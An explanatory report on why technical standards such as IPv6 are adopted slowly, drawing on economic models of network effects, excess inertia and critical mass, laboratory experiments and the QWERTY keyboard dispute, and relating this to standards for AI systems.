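# Why technical standards are adopted slowly, and what that means for standards that govern AI

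## What is a standard, and when has it been adopted?

Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6) is a set of rules for addressing and sending data across the Internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the Internet's core rules, published the first specification in December 1995 and a revised one in December 1998. IPv6 was meant to replace version 4 (IPv4), which had too few addresses for the devices people were expected to connect. It still reaches only about half of Internet users. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first exceeded 50% on 28 March 2026, in data going back to 2008.

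Standards are often published years, sometimes decades, before most of their intended users adopt them, and IPv6 is an extreme case. This delay is the adoption lag. It matters for AI because governments and companies are now writing standards for AI systems, and a standard that few developers follow does little to make those systems compatible or safe.

### Who writes standards

In the broad sense, a standard is a published set of rules or specifications meant for common and repeated use. The two largest international standards bodies use a narrower official definition, which also requires consensus among the drafters and approval by a recognised organisation (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). The broad sense is more useful for studying adoption, because many of the standards computers rely on never went through a recognised organisation.

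A protocol, such as IPv6, is a standard that fixes how systems format and exchange data. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond observe in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) that the line between a protocol and a standard is blurred in practice. A protocol may begin as one group's proposal and become the standard simply because enough people use it.

A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains standards. Formal standards bodies are recognised by governments. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote. Consortia are groups led by industry or engineers, without official authority. One example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which gives governments no formal role and expects proposals to come with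 working code. Single companies also publish standards and try to persuade others to use them. The AI company Anthropic did this in November 2024 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format for connecting AI systems to outside tools. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others, which made it a consortium standard.

The formal bodies are the most visible of these, but they write a minority of the standards in an ordinary computer. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* cites a 2010 count that identified 251 standards in a laptop, of which 44% came from consortia, 36% from formal bodies and 20% from single companies.

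Official backing also does not guarantee that a standard will be used. In the 1980s, ISO and the forerunner of the ITU's standards arm developed a full set of networking standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in competition with TCP/IP, the protocols the Internet now runs on. OSI had the support of the European Community, the national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC, but TCP/IP had working code and a fast-growing body of users. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees drafting OSI were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP.

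At that point OSI lacked users, and most of a networking standard's value comes from its users. Each user gains when others use the standard too, which economists call a network effect. An email system with two members is worth very little to either of them, however well designed it is.

### From publication to use

"Adopted" can mean several things. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the IETF, lists three signs that a protocol has failed. The first is a lack of implementation, meaning that no mainstream product supports the protocol. The second is a lack of deployment, meaning that nobody installs the products that support it, or people install them but leave the feature switched off. The third is a lack of use, meaning that the protocol is running but no application uses it. Implementation, deployment and use are therefore the stages a standard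 passes through after publication.

Every new protocol shows all three signs of failure, so Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before judging an average one. They consider a lack of products or users, usually described as a chicken-and-egg problem, to be only a symptom. In their view, the cause is often that someone whose work is needed for the next stage has too little to gain from doing it.

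Their example of a protocol that stalled between stages is multicast between networks. Ordinarily, a broadcaster with a thousand viewers sends a thousand copies of the same stream. With multicast it sends one, and routers make copies where the paths divide. The specification was open and the code was free. But a stream could cross from one company's network to another's only if every router on the path supported multicast, so an operator that switched it on alone gained almost nothing. Network operators also had to change their equipment, while most of the benefit went to applications. Some operators stood to lose revenue because they charged customers by the amount of data sent. Multicast within a single local link has done far better, but between networks the industry mostly kept sending separate copies.

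IPv6 has got past all three signs of failure, yet people who measure it disagree widely about how far it has come, partly because they count at different stages. APNIC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, measures the ability to use IPv6 separately from its use. APNIC's *How we measure* (2025) explains that it places 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day, each with a small script that makes the viewer's browser fetch several items. One item is available only over IPv6, so a browser that retrieves it is capable of using IPv6. Another is available over both IPv4 and IPv6, and APNIC checks which one the browser picks. Some capable browsers try both and pick IPv4 because the IPv6 path is sometimes slower, so counting capable browsers overstates how many use IPv6.

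Measured adoption also depends on who is in the sample. In April 2026 APNIC put worldwide IPv6 capability at 42%, while Google put it at 50%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to APNIC's weighting of its results by the number of Internet users in each country, which gives India and China a large influence on the total. The two sets of figures roughly agree for individual countries. Capability varies widely between countries, from 73% in France to 4% in Egypt on Ford's figures, so few countries are close to the worldwide figure of 50%.

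A website can count as an adopter of IPv6 and still break for a visitor who has only IPv6. Singh's *The Web Looks IPv6-Ready Until You Look Beneath the Surface* examined 8,500 websites in 28 countries and found that 67% supported IPv6 at their own address. But a modern page also loads scripts, fonts and images from dozens of other companies' servers, and only 47% of those outside domains supported it. The share of requests that went to IPv6-capable domains was even lower for scripts (37%) and style files (32%), and a page may not display at all without them.

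IPv6's share is lower when measured by traffic than by Google's count of users. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content, sees about 40% of packets travel over IPv6, according to Jacobs in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time*. The network engineer Randy Bush was unimpressed by Google's milestone. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), he wrote "That's us humans looking at youtube" and pointed to a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to one another and where IPv6 made up about 10%. That figure is probably too low, because the big video and content companies, which have moved to IPv6, keep copies of their material inside Internet providers' networks, as Jordi Palet noted in a comment on APNIC's article. A film may cross an exchange once and then go out to thousands of homes from the provider's copy.

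These numbers are all correct, but they give different adoption lags. By Google's count, half of users had IPv6 a little over 30 years after the first specification came out, while APNIC's count has not yet reached half.

Outsiders can at least measure the adoption of IPv6. Adoption is much harder to track for standards on how an organisation should behave, because a company can announce that it complies, or even obtain a certificate, without changing much of what its staff do. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, partly because no public dataset records who has adopted which standard. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems, dates only from December 2023, so by Thaler and Aboba's rule of thumb it would be premature to call it a failure before the end of 2028.

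### Two kinds of standard

Multicast and ISO/IEC 42001 serve quite different purposes, and a standard's purpose affects who has a reason to adopt it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sorted standards by the problem they address. They distinguished coordination problems from problems in which one party's conduct harms another, and physical or technological effects from effects that come from public policy. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting four problems to AI.

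| Problem | What happens without a standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological interconnection | Products do not work together | Railway tracks of different gauges |
| Transactional interconnection | Organisations bargain over terms each time | Common licences for sharing AI models and data |
| Physical externality | One party's activity harms others | Pollution, or an unsafe AI system |
| Policy externality | One jurisdiction's rules affect people elsewhere | EU rules that companies follow outside the EU |

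To explain why adoption is slow, we need to distinguish only two kinds of standard. An interoperability standard lets products or organisations work together. An externality standard limits harm to others, so much of its benefit goes to people other than the adopter.

Adopting a standard can be a coordination problem, in which a firm loses by moving alone but gains if enough others move too. Suppose that ten firms could each install a common message format at a cost of 3, and that the format is worth 1 to a firm for every other firm that has it. The first firm to install it loses 3. With three other adopters a firm breaks even, and with all nine it gains 6. Every firm may hesitate at the start, but if five agree to move together, each of them gains 1, and the rest then have good reason to join.

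Now suppose ten factories share a river. A filter costs its owner 3 and spares each of the ten, including the owner, damage worth 1. If all ten install filters, each is better off by 7. But a factory that installs a filter pays 3 and gets back only 1, whatever the others do. Even if they all agree to install filters, each would still save money by quietly leaving its own off. Game theorists call this a Prisoners' Dilemma, and Abbott and Snidal see the same structure in ordinary externalities. Some outside pressure, such as a law, customer demand or the risk to a company's reputation, has to make installing a filter worthwhile.

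This report groups policy externalities with the externality standards because the cost again falls on outsiders, but they fit that category only loosely. A company that sells in many countries saves money when one set of rules satisfies all of them, which is closer to an interoperability gain. Roberts and Ziosi note that many international AI standards aim both to make AI safer and to align different countries' rules.

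Roberts and Ziosi conclude that interoperability standards need little outside encouragement, while standards against physical harm typically need a good deal. Their claim about interoperability standards is too simple. IPv6 is one, and its adoption has been very slow, in part because a machine that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Interoperability standards can stall when too few others have adopted them, but they do not face the river problem, in which holding out remains cheaper even after everyone else has acted.

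### Slow to write, slow to spread

People who complain that standards are slow often mean the drafting. Roberts and Ziosi give ISO's development times as 18, 24 or 36 months, which is long in a field where companies release new models every few months. The committee procedures in ISO/IEC (2026) show how that time is spent. They took effect on 5 October 2026, following the timetable ISO (2026) sent its members in May.

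A new project starts with a ballot of the member countries, normally open for 12 weeks. To go ahead, the project needs approval from two thirds of those voting, and at least four or five countries must promise to provide experts. A working group then drafts until its members reach consensus. National bodies usually get 8 to 16 weeks to comment on the committee's draft, which is followed by an enquiry draft and a final draft. If a project has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, the central office cancels it, though the committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Preliminary work, which may take another 24 months, does not count towards the limit. A project that used every allowance could therefore take about six years to reach its final vote.

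There are quicker routes, such as an outside organisation writing a specification and submitting it for approval, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these bring less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard. Some of their interviewees also complained that wider participation brought in newcomers who reopened questions the committee had nearly agreed on.

Slow drafting can reduce adoption. TCP/IP gained users while OSI was still being drafted. Under ISO/IEC procedures, committees should now cancel or convert a project that would finish only after the market had settled on something else.

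Even so, adoption can take far longer than drafting. The IETF decided on the outline of IPv6 in 1994, according to APNIC, and published the first specification in 1995. Adoption has taken more than 30 years so far. The following sections are mostly about delays in adoption, and return to drafting time only where a law has to wait for a standard.

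## Why do users keep an old standard when they would all prefer a new one?

Users often keep an old standard because it suits them better. It is harder to explain why an industry would keep one when all its members would be better off on the new standard. This might happen to the ten firms in the previous section, each of which is reluctant to be the first to adopt a common message format.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms that would all prefer a new standard will switch to it if they know each other's preferences, but may keep the old one if they have to guess. They use the term "excess inertia" for staying with the old standard even though switching would bring greater total benefits.

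### When everyone's preferences are known

When a product has network effects, meaning it is worth more as more people use it, users have to act on what they expect others to do. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who choose a product before they know how many others will. Each buyer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the product's value to that buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects, and v(y) is the value those users add. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. If they had expected something else, several sellers might have shared the market, even with the same costs and tastes.

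Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their literature survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, call network effects strong when they outweigh each user's own preference between the two standards. Each user then wants to do whatever the others do. If all users had to choose at the same moment, "all stay" and "all switch" would both be stable, so an industry could keep the old standard even if everyone would prefer that all switch.

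Firms seldom choose at the same moment, though, and Farrell and Saloner's first result applies when they choose in sequence. Suppose there are ten firms, none can undo a switch, and each knows that all ten would gain from switching together. The proof starts with the last firm and works backwards.

If the other nine firms have switched, the tenth can either join them or be the only one left on the old standard. It prefers having all ten on the new standard to having all ten on the old, and being alone on the old standard would be worse still, so it switches. The ninth firm can work this out. If the first eight have switched, it knows that the tenth will follow if it switches too. If it stays, it will share the old standard with at most one other firm, which is worse than what it had before, so it switches. The eighth firm reasons in the same way about the ninth and tenth, and so on back to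 the first, which switches because it knows the rest will follow.

This works even if some firms gain more than others, as long as each gains something. But each firm must be certain what every later firm prefers and that those firms will reason correctly. Farrell and Klemperer accept the conclusion only "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". That trust may be reasonable for a handful of companies that meet regularly, but it is much less reasonable for the thousands of network operators who had to decide about IPv6.

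### Leaders, followers and refusers

Farrell and Saloner then suppose that each firm knows how much it would gain but has only a rough idea of how much the other would. Their model has two stages. A firm can switch in the first, or wait to see what the other does and then decide in the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each have a type, i, which measures how well the new standard suits them. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each firm knows only its own type. The table gives a firm's payoff relative to what it would get if both firms stayed with the old standard.

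| | Other firm switches | Other firm stays |
|---|---|---|
| This firm switches | 2i − 0.8 | 2i − 1.8 |
| This firm stays | −0.4 | 0 |

The network effect appears in both rows. A firm that switches is worse off by 1 if the other firm does not switch too, and a firm that stays is worse off by 0.4 if the other firm switches.

If the other firm has already switched, a firm gains 2i − 0.8 by following and loses 0.4 by staying, so it follows if its type, i, is above 0.2. It prefers a joint switch to no switch only if 2i − 0.8 is above zero, so its type must be above 0.4. A firm between 0.2 and 0.4 would prefer that neither firm switched, but it will follow to avoid being left behind. Only a firm above 0.9 would be glad to switch even if it ended up alone.

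Leading is riskier than following. A firm that switches first will have company unless the other's type is below 0.2, so it has an 80% chance of a joint switch and a 20% chance of being stranded. Its expected payoff is 0.8(2i − 0.8) + 0.2(2i − 1.8), which comes to 2i − 1. If it waits instead, it can still follow should the other firm lead, and if neither leads, both stay and it gets zero. At the type where leading and waiting are equally good, the other firm leads with probability 1 − i, which gives

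2i − 1 = (1 − i)(2i − 0.8).

This simplifies to i² − 0.4i − 0.1 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.574. Firms above that threshold switch first, those between 0.2 and 0.574 wait and switch only if the other firm does, and those below 0.2 never switch.

A firm of type 0.55 would gain 0.3 from a joint switch, a fair amount on this scale. If it switches first, its expected gain is 0.10, because the other firm may not follow. If it waits, its expected gain is 0.13, because there is a 43% chance that the other firm will switch first. So it waits, and if the other firm is also of type 0.55, neither switches.

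In the symmetric form of excess inertia, both firms favour the switch but stay with the old standard. This happens whenever both firms' types fall between 0.4 and 0.574, which is about 3% of cases.

In the asymmetric form, one firm favours the switch and the other opposes it, but the first would gain more than the second would lose. With types of 0.55 and 0.35, the first firm would gain 0.3 from a joint switch and the second would lose 0.1. The second firm would follow if the first switched, but the first does not favour the switch strongly enough to lead. This happens in another 3% of cases, so across both forms the two firms forgo a combined gain about 6% of the time.

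The model can also produce the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which a keen firm switches first and a reluctant one follows at a loss greater than the leader's gain. With these numbers, that happens in fewer than one case in a thousand. A much more common failure, in about 17% of cases, is that one firm switches and the other doesn't follow. The firms are then on different standards, and their combined payoff is always lower than if both had stayed. These percentages depend on the invented payoffs, but they illustrate why a firm might hesitate to go first. Both firms switch half the time, but the leader cannot know beforehand whether the other will follow.

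### What talk can and cannot fix

Farrell and Saloner consider what happens when firms can send each other free, nonbinding messages about which outcome they prefer before anyone moves. They find that this communication removes symmetric inertia but makes asymmetric inertia worse.

The same example shows why. A firm says it favours the switch if its type is above 0.4. If both firms say so, each knows that the other will switch too, so both do. Neither has a reason to lie, because a firm that opposed the switch would make it more likely by claiming to favour it.

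If the messages differ, however, the keen firm learns that the other's type is below 0.4. Half of the firms in that range are refusers, so the chance of being followed drops from 80% to 50%. The average payoff from leading is now 2i − 1.3, so the keen firm leads only if its type is above 0.65, up from 0.574. Asymmetric inertia rises from 3% of cases to about 6%.

Talk therefore hardly changes the share of cases in which the firms forgo a gain. It still helps, because fewer leaders are stranded and firms that agree always move together. It raises the two firms' average combined gain by about 8%.

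Standards committee meetings let firms have this kind of conversation, and Farrell and Klemperer list consensus standard-setting among the institutions that can stop an industry from splitting. The model suggests that such meetings work best when the members already agree without knowing it. When they disagree, an honest discussion may persuade those who favor the new standard not to attempt the switch. Discussion alone does not compensate the firm that would lose 0.1, although the firm that stands to gain 0.3 could in principle pay it.

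### Testing the model on people

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016) ran what they believe was the first laboratory test of this model. Students in Oslo played 1,913 two-person games for money. Each player drew a private number between 0 and 10 and chose between a circle and a square. These labels were meant to keep feelings about new technology from affecting the choice. The payoffs had the same structure as in the example above. In one version, players should have followed if their number was above 3 and led if it was above 6. A second version halved the payoff for switching alone, which raised the threshold for leading to 7.3.

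Followers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. When the other player led, followers did follow in 90% of cases in the first version and 87% in the second. When the other player stayed, followers also stayed in 92% and 93% of cases, respectively.

The players were worse at leading. In the first version, anyone with a number above 7 did best to switch whatever the other player did, and 92% of them led. In the second version, players with equally high numbers should also have led, but only because they could expect the other player to follow, and 71% of them did lead. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that people hesitate to lead when the decision depends on what they believe someone else will do. If the same is true of firms, real industries have more inertia than the 1985 model predicts.

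Letting the players exchange a message first helped considerably, but the evidence comes from a single session with 20 students. In a further analysis that allows for players making mistakes, Heggedal and colleagues find that insuring leaders against failure or subsidising a joint switch reduced efficiency.

They also point to a similar experiment by Brindisi and colleagues (2014), in which players were unsure both how good the new option was and how much the other player liked it. One player's move had much less influence on the other's in that experiment. A new standard usually involves both kinds of doubt, so a real bandwagon may be weaker than the one in the Oslo experiment.

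This hesitation also occurs in real markets. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of AM stereo radio in the United States, where the government declined to choose among competing standards. They were similar and demand was limited, so nobody had much reason to take the lead, and adoption stalled. Another study they cite found that the mere announcement of a rival disc format, DIVX, delayed the adoption of DVDs.

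### Switching too soon

*Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1992) identifies conditions under which a market with network effects has "insufficient friction" and rushes into a new technology that does not work with the old one. By the early 1990s, many economists had assumed that such markets favor whatever is already in place.

The result is consistent with Farrell and Saloner because the two models describe different situations. In the 1985 model, nobody owns either standard and only users make decisions. In the 1992 model, firms sell the technologies and decide whether to make them compatible. A firm that owns a new technology can win over early buyers with a low price and earn the money back later. People who switch also have little reason to consider the users they leave behind, whose network shrinks. Farrell and Klemperer give this as the general reason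 why private incentives to switch can be too strong as well as too weak.

Katz and Shapiro also find that the firm introducing the new technology is biased against making it compatible with the old. In their 1985 model, by contrast, firms with large networks or good reputations resisted compatibility, even when it would have benefited everyone taken together, while small firms sometimes wanted it even when it was not worthwhile overall. This is probably because a newcomer with a better product hopes to take the whole market, while a small firm with an ordinary one wants access to its rivals' users. In either case, the companies that control a technology cannot be relied on to choose the right amount of compatibility.

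So excess inertia and excess momentum are both possible in theory, but we cannot tell from theory which is more common. An open standard such as IPv6, which no company owns or sells, looks much more like the 1985 model.

### The keyboard dispute

Economists have usually turned to the typewriter for evidence of inertia in a real market. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the QWERTY keyboard won through small accidents in the 1880s and then became impossible to dislodge. Its early lead was slight, but typists learnt it and manufacturers built it because they expected it to win.

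David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn and adding another ball of the same colour after each draw. If one colour's advantage grows quickly enough, nearly all the balls end up that colour, and the first few draws largely decide which colour it is.

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented the supposedly better design in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that were right, the world's offices had for decades passed up an investment that would have quickly paid for itself.

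Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies in *The Fable of the Keys* and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They wrote a livelier account for general readers, *Typing Errors*, in the magazine *Reason*. They had trouble finding the Navy report and eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

The report describes 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who had further training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the improvement at both ends. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone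 cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.

Correcting for that would still leave the QWERTY group with the smaller gain. But the comparison is unreliable, because the report does not explain how the Navy chose the typists or whether the two groups were equally able. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but started out typing poorly, so they may have had unusual room to improve. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and, according to a later researcher, Earle Strong, ran the experiment.

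Strong ran his own test in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. He concluded that retraining typists on Dvorak was no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY, and would never pay for itself. In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a review sympathetic to the critics, Lewin (2001) notes that the critics do not consider Strong's study faultless either, but object that almost everyone writing on the subject had ignored it. They also cite later ergonomic studies, which found no clear advantage for Dvorak.

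This evidence refutes the ten-day claim, which was the best-known example of a huge loss from lock-in. It does not prove that QWERTY is the best layout. Farrell and Klemperer report that many people who study keyboard design still think Dvorak's layout is better for someone starting from scratch, and even the critics accept that QWERTY may be a few per cent worse.

Even a small disadvantage to QWERTY would show that people value a shared keyboard, because a beginner has nothing to unlearn. Suppose that Dvorak is 5% faster and that a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing. Choosing QWERTY then costs about 1% of earnings, and beginners choose it anyway. Farrell and Klemperer infer that using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least that much, although most people would have guessed that network effects in keyboards are weak. They find the alternative explanation, that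 QWERTY's disadvantage is negligible, hard to believe because the same layout has persisted, with minor changes, across languages and through a century of changing technology.

David's history of QWERTY is stronger as an account of how a market can settle on a standard early than as proof that the market settled on a bad one. Lewin reports that David later described the article as an illustration and a plea for more economic history. The Dvorak keyboard did not exist when QWERTY became the standard. And if retraining costs a trained typist more than it brings in, the typist is right to keep using QWERTY, for reasons other than inertia.

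Slow adoption does not by itself show excess inertia. IPv6 is still only partly adopted after thirty years, but to call that excess inertia, one would have to show that a faster switch would have been worth more than it cost.

### Do markets pick the better standard?

Liebowitz and Margolis went on to examine other famous cases, including Betamax against VHS and Macintosh against Windows. According to Lewin, they contend that nobody has ever satisfactorily documented a harmful case of lock-in. This is hard to settle from history because nobody can rerun the 1880s with a different keyboard in the lead, but researchers can rerun markets in a laboratory as often as they like.

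In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether a better platform could overtake an inferior one that had a head start. Four players, two of each type, chose between two platforms. Like buyers and sellers, they did better when their platform had more players of the opposite type and fewer of their own. Only the inferior platform was open for the first five rounds, and players could use either for the next ten. The better platform won almost every time. Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), announced that the market always goes to the superior platform. In a follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found the same result when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

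*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) repeated the experiment and got the same result with the original payoffs, but not after changing one of them. It nearly doubled the reward for a player who was on the inferior platform with both players of the opposite type and no competitor, like a seller with a local monopoly. The better platform's share then fell below 30% in one set of games, even though the change should in theory have made no difference, because such a monopoly cannot last. A head start for the inferior platform now also lowered the probability that a player chose the better one by roughly 10 percentage points.

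In these failures the players kept switching platforms instead of settling on the inferior one, so they also differed from the QWERTY case. About a quarter of the players changed their choice from one round to the next. The experiments suggest that people can often abandon a bad standard when the group has only four members, they can see the payoffs and they can try again a minute later. An industry deciding whether to replace its equipment has none of these advantages.

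In a separate paper, Liebowitz and Margolis give another reason to doubt that network effects cause much harm. They argue that many networks have an owner, who profits when the network grows and will therefore charge new users less than they cost to serve. Where there is no owner, the people who most need to be compatible can often arrange it among themselves. For example, a family can agree on one video format, and so can two companies that do a lot of business together.

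The argument is strong for telephone companies and computer platforms but weak for open standards. Nobody can charge for the use of IPv6, so nobody can recover the cost of paying the first networks to install it. Two network operators also gain little from a private agreement when their customers want to reach the whole Internet. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a network without an owner can end up too small, although they deny that this leads people to choose the wrong network.

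## Why does adopting first cost more, and when does it pay?

For years, the first network operators to install IPv6 had few others to use it with. An operator that waited gave up little and could join a much larger network later.

An early adopter in this position faces a first-mover disadvantage, which is a net loss, after counting any later benefits, that it could have avoided by adopting later. The factories on the river, described earlier, lose on balance when they install filters, but they don't face a first-mover disadvantage, because the tenth factory to install a filter loses exactly as much as the first.

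### Early newcomers and stranded users

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, examined what happens when an industry can only switch gradually. In the first of their two models, existing users never leave the old standard, while newcomers arrive steadily and choose between the old standard and the new one. The new network can therefore grow no faster than newcomers arrive.

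Switching to a new standard can harm two groups. Early newcomers join a network with few users and have to wait for it to grow. People already using the old standard, called the installed base, are left on a network that has stopped growing. For example, owners of Standard 8 home-movie equipment had more trouble buying supplies after Super 8 came out. There can be too little switching because the first newcomer to choose the new standard ignores the benefit to later ones, or too much because all the newcomers ignore the harm to the installed base.

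*Notes on “Installed Base and Compatibility”* (Lai, 2009) works through a version of the model in which every extra user adds the same amount of benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one newcomer arrives each year and everyone discounts future benefits at 10% a year. The table shows the present value of gains and losses compared with everyone staying on the old standard.

| | Too little switching | Too much switching |
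|---|---|---|
| Installed base | 10 users | 20 users |
| Yearly value of the old standard | 40, plus 1 per user | 40, plus 1 per user |
| Yearly value of the new standard | 5, plus 4 per user | 75, plus 1 per user |
| Newcomers' combined gain from switching | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Installed base's loss | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| What newcomers do | Stay with the old | Switch to the new |

In the first case, the new standard is initially worth only 5 a year to the first newcomer, while the old one is worth 50. Even if everyone who arrives later chooses the new standard, it takes more than 11 years to catch up. The first newcomer values leading the switch at 450 and being the last to join the old standard at 500, so it joins the old one. The next newcomer faces a slightly larger installed base for the old standard and has even less reason to lead. This is excess inertia, because if all the newcomers had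 switched, the gains to those arriving after the first five years would have exceeded the losses to those arriving earlier.

In the second case, the new standard is worth 75 a year even to someone who uses it alone, so the first newcomer adopts it without worrying about who will follow, and the rest do the same. Each of the 20 existing users loses 100 because no one joins their network any more. Their combined loss is greater than the newcomers' gain, an outcome called excess momentum.

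The two cases differ mainly in when adopters benefit. A new standard that is useful immediately can spread too fast. If a standard's value depends on other users, it may not spread at all, and most communication protocols are closer to this case.

Farrell and Saloner's other model has only two existing users, who get chances to switch at random times, perhaps when their equipment wears out. Whoever switches first is alone on the new standard until the other's next chance. Suppose a joint switch would be worth 1 a year to each of them, again with 10% discounting. If the other user's next chance is two years away on average, switching first is worthwhile as long as the first user loses no more than 5 a year while alone. If it is ten years away on average, the limit falls to 1 a year. Switching first is therefore harder to justify in industries that replace their equipment slowly.

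Both users may want to switch and still hold back, each hoping the other will go first. Economists call this the penguin effect, after penguins that want to dive for fish but wait for others to enter the water first in case there is a predator.

Announcing a new product before it is ready can change whether people adopt it. Some people who would have bought the old product wait for the new one, so on launch day the old network is smaller and the new one already has users. Suppose a product is useless until it has a dozen users. If it appears without warning, no newcomer wants to be first, but if a dozen people have waited for it, it is useful immediately. Farrell and Saloner show that an announcement can make a product succeed when it would otherwise certainly have failed. This does not necessarily benefit people overall, because it may strand the many people who already use the old product.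 The seller of the old product can respond by temporarily cutting its price to attract newcomers until the old network is too large to challenge.

A published draft of a standard is also a kind of preannouncement. It may attract early users, but if the final version is late, people may wait years for it.

### A hundred networks

The cost of going first is easiest to see with a single standard. Suppose each of 100 networks can adopt a protocol that costs 30 a year to run and returns 1 a year for every other network that has adopted it. The first adopter has no other network to connect to and loses 30 a year. The 31st has 30 others to connect to and breaks even. If all 100 adopt, each gains 69 a year, for a total of 6,900 a year.

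Critical mass is the smallest number of adopters at which none of them loses by adopting, which here is 31. If the networks all knew this and trusted one another to act on it, the backward reasoning in the previous section would lead the first one to adopt at once, but it would be relying on 99 other networks.

How much the first adopter loses depends on how quickly the others follow. If one network joins each year, the first loses 30 in the first year, 29 in the second, and so on. Its losses total 465 over 30 years, and it does not recover the money until year 61. The 31st network to join never loses anything. If 31 networks join within a few weeks, the first adopter loses very little.

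The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | First adopter's result in its first year if nobody follows | First adopter to break even unaided | Subsidy needed | Each network's yearly gain if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year subsidies | 0 | 31st | 465 | 69 |
| 31 networks start together | Does not arise | All 31 at once | 0 | 69 |
| Tools that cut the yearly cost to 10 | −10 | 11th | 55 to remove the remaining losses | 89 |
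| A stand-alone benefit of 30 a year | 0 | 1st | 0 | 99 |

Each early adopter receives a subsidy equal to the yearly loss it faces on joining: 30 for the first, 29 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the thirtieth. The subsidies total 465, far less than a gain of 6,900 a year, but one year of payments is enough only if the networks reach critical mass within that year. If one network joined each year, the early adopters would together lose 4,960 before the 31st joined.

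In theory, a sponsor could get the same result at no cost by promising to cover any network's loss in any year when too few others have adopted. If the networks believe the promise, they all adopt and the sponsor never pays. Farrell and Klemperer note that contracts like this are unusual in network markets. Buyers may doubt that a new supplier could afford to pay everyone at once, or may suspect hidden conditions in the contract.

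A joint start needs no subsidy, but it is fragile. None of the 31 networks gains until a 32nd joins, and if one drops out, the other 30 each lose 1 a year. Small uncertainties about timing can also undo such a plan, according to a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz that Farrell and Klemperer describe. Two firms agree on a date, but either might finish the work slightly early or late. If a day alone on the new standard costs more than a day alone on the old one, each firm prefers to aim a little later than the other, and neither ends up switching.

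Competitors have nevertheless managed to adopt a standard together. Large websites worried that turning on IPv6 would break their service for a small share of visitors, who might then go to a competitor. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) credits much of the success of World IPv6 Launch to the Internet Society, a non-profit that persuaded competitors to move at around the same time. In an earlier trial, World IPv6 Day, participants planned to turn IPv6 off again at the end of the day, which limited their risk. Some found no problems and left it on.

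Cheaper tools reduce the problem, but the first adopter still loses 10. A stand-alone benefit of 30 removes the problem. A fax machine has no stand-alone benefit, because it is useless until someone else has one too. Farrell and Klemperer report that several writers attribute the video recorder's success to such a benefit, because its owner could use it even if nobody else had one.

Thaler and Aboba draw the same contrast for Internet protocols. Some protocols bring more benefit than cost from the start, while others cost more than they return at first and become more beneficial as more people adopt them. Both kinds can eventually succeed, but the second is much harder to start because the initial adopters lose their investment if nobody follows. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address, is of the first kind. A household or company that installs it benefits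 immediately, whether or not anyone else does the same.

### Starting the adoption of security protocols

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, applied this reasoning to protocols that protect Internet traffic. They assume that users can adopt instantly and lose nothing by adopting late, so each waits until the benefit exceeds the cost. If everyone waits, a protocol may gain no users even though many would benefit from adopting it together.

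They also doubt the assumption, made in the example of 100 networks, that each additional user adds as much value as the last. They prefer a model in which the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so the first few connections matter most. If full adoption were still worth 99 to each network, the fifth adopter would already come out ahead, and the subsidies needed would fall from 465 to about 52. An estimate of critical mass therefore depends heavily on whom the early adopters want to connect to. For example, a company that exchanges most of its traffic with four others may need only those four to adopt.

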